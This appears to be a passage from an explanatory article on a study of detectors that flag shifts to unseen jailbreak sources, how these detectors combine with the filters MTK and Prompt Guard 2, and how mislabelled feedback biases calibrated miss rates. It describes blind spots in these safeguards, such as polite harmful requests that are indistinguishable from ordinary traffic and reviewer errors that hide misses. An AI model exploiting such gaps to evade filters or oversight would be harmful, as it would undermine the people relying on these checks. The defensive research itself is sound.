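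The researchers left out each of eleven attack methods in turn and treated it as the unseen source. Each test stream held 1,000 prompts and switched sources halfway. The windowed method detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source, and the cumulative method detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each raised alarms in fewer than 1% of the switches between known sources. The cumulative method works better because it can add up weak evidence over hundreds of prompts. When the researchers limited it to the last ten prompts, its detection rate dropped to 37.7%. The windowed method's advantage is that prompts from before a switch stop affecting it after 12 new ones.

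The detection rate was higher when the unseen source differed more from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods.

Qian and colleagues then added the detectors to two existing jailbreak filters, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, for instance to a stricter review. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks each system caught and, in brackets, the share of prompts that only the detector escalated.

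| Filter | Alone | With windowed detector | With cumulative detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% (8.0%) | 49.7% (10.9%) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% (12.1%) | 40.0% (16.1%) |

The share of successful attacks that the detectors escalated therefore rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. For every 100 additional prompts they escalated, they caught 5 to 8 more of these attacks. The researchers replayed stored prompts for one chatbot and assumed that escalation always prevents a harmful reply, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

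The test streams contained only attack prompts. Harmless prompts don't come from a known attack source either, so an operator would have to filter them out first or treat ordinary traffic as another known source. Treating it as a known source could cause the detector to miss polite requests for help hurting someone. Qian and colleagues prove that if prompts from a new source produce p-values with the same distribution as those from a known source, no detector based on these p-values can tell the two sources apart, however long it runs. That could happen with polite harmful requests and ordinary traffic if the representation mostly captures tone.

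### An alarm about inputs does not choose a label

If the representation does capture the difference, and polite requests for help hurting someone trigger an alarm, the alarm still gives no evidence about whether the injury rule or the hostility rule is right. The detector uses only the requests, so it would raise the alarm at the same moment under either rule. A change of font or topic could also trigger it, even if both rules give the changed requests the same labels.

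An alarm is still useful because it helps the operator choose what to label. Labelling at random would find few of these requests, but after an alarm, the operator can have people label the recent ones. Qian and colleagues suggest adding the new source to the list of known ones and calibrating prediction sets for it with max-p aggregation, though they didn't test this step. It requires newly collected prompts, because the ones that triggered the alarm were selected for being unusual.

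One correct label would then decide between the two rules, but the reviewer has to be able to judge the request. Suppose someone politely asks a technical question, and only a specialist would see that the answer could help cause an injury. A reviewer without that knowledge labels it safe. The hostility rule also predicts "safe", so the operator takes the label as evidence for the wrong rule. As with other errors that annotators share, more reviewers with the same background would give the same answer.

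Adaptive conformal inference passes this mistake on to the threshold. If the set is {safe} and the reviewer agrees, the method records a hit, although the set missed the correct label. In the long run,

true miss rate = α + share of misses recorded as hits − share of hits recorded as misses,

as long as the working level stays within its usual range. If such requests make up 5% of traffic and reviewers call all of them safe, the true miss rate is 15% when the operator sees 10%.

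*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proves a bound for a closely related update that adjusts the threshold directly. The bound depends on the same imbalance between the two kinds of error. Random errors usually raise coverage, because hits are far more common than misses and so more hits are recorded wrongly. If 5% of the feedback is wrong at random and the target miss rate is 10%, the true miss rate falls to about 5.6%, and the sets are larger than necessary. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that random errors in the labels can either raise or lower coverage. With two labels and a 90% coverage target, they raise it if the average set holds fewer than 1.8 labels and lower it if the average is higher.

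Wang and colleagues propose, among other remedies, ignoring feedback that can't be true, such as a reported miss when the set contained every label. That filter wouldn't help with the technical question, because a reviewer's label of "safe" is consistent with a set that contains only "safe".

Even a specialist can't settle every case. A chemist may know exactly what an answer would enable, but the platform's policy may not say whether a polite request for it counts as harmful. The chemist then has to choose a definition of "harmful", and another chemist might choose differently. The operator has to decide which definition applies before either chemist's label can be used for calibration.
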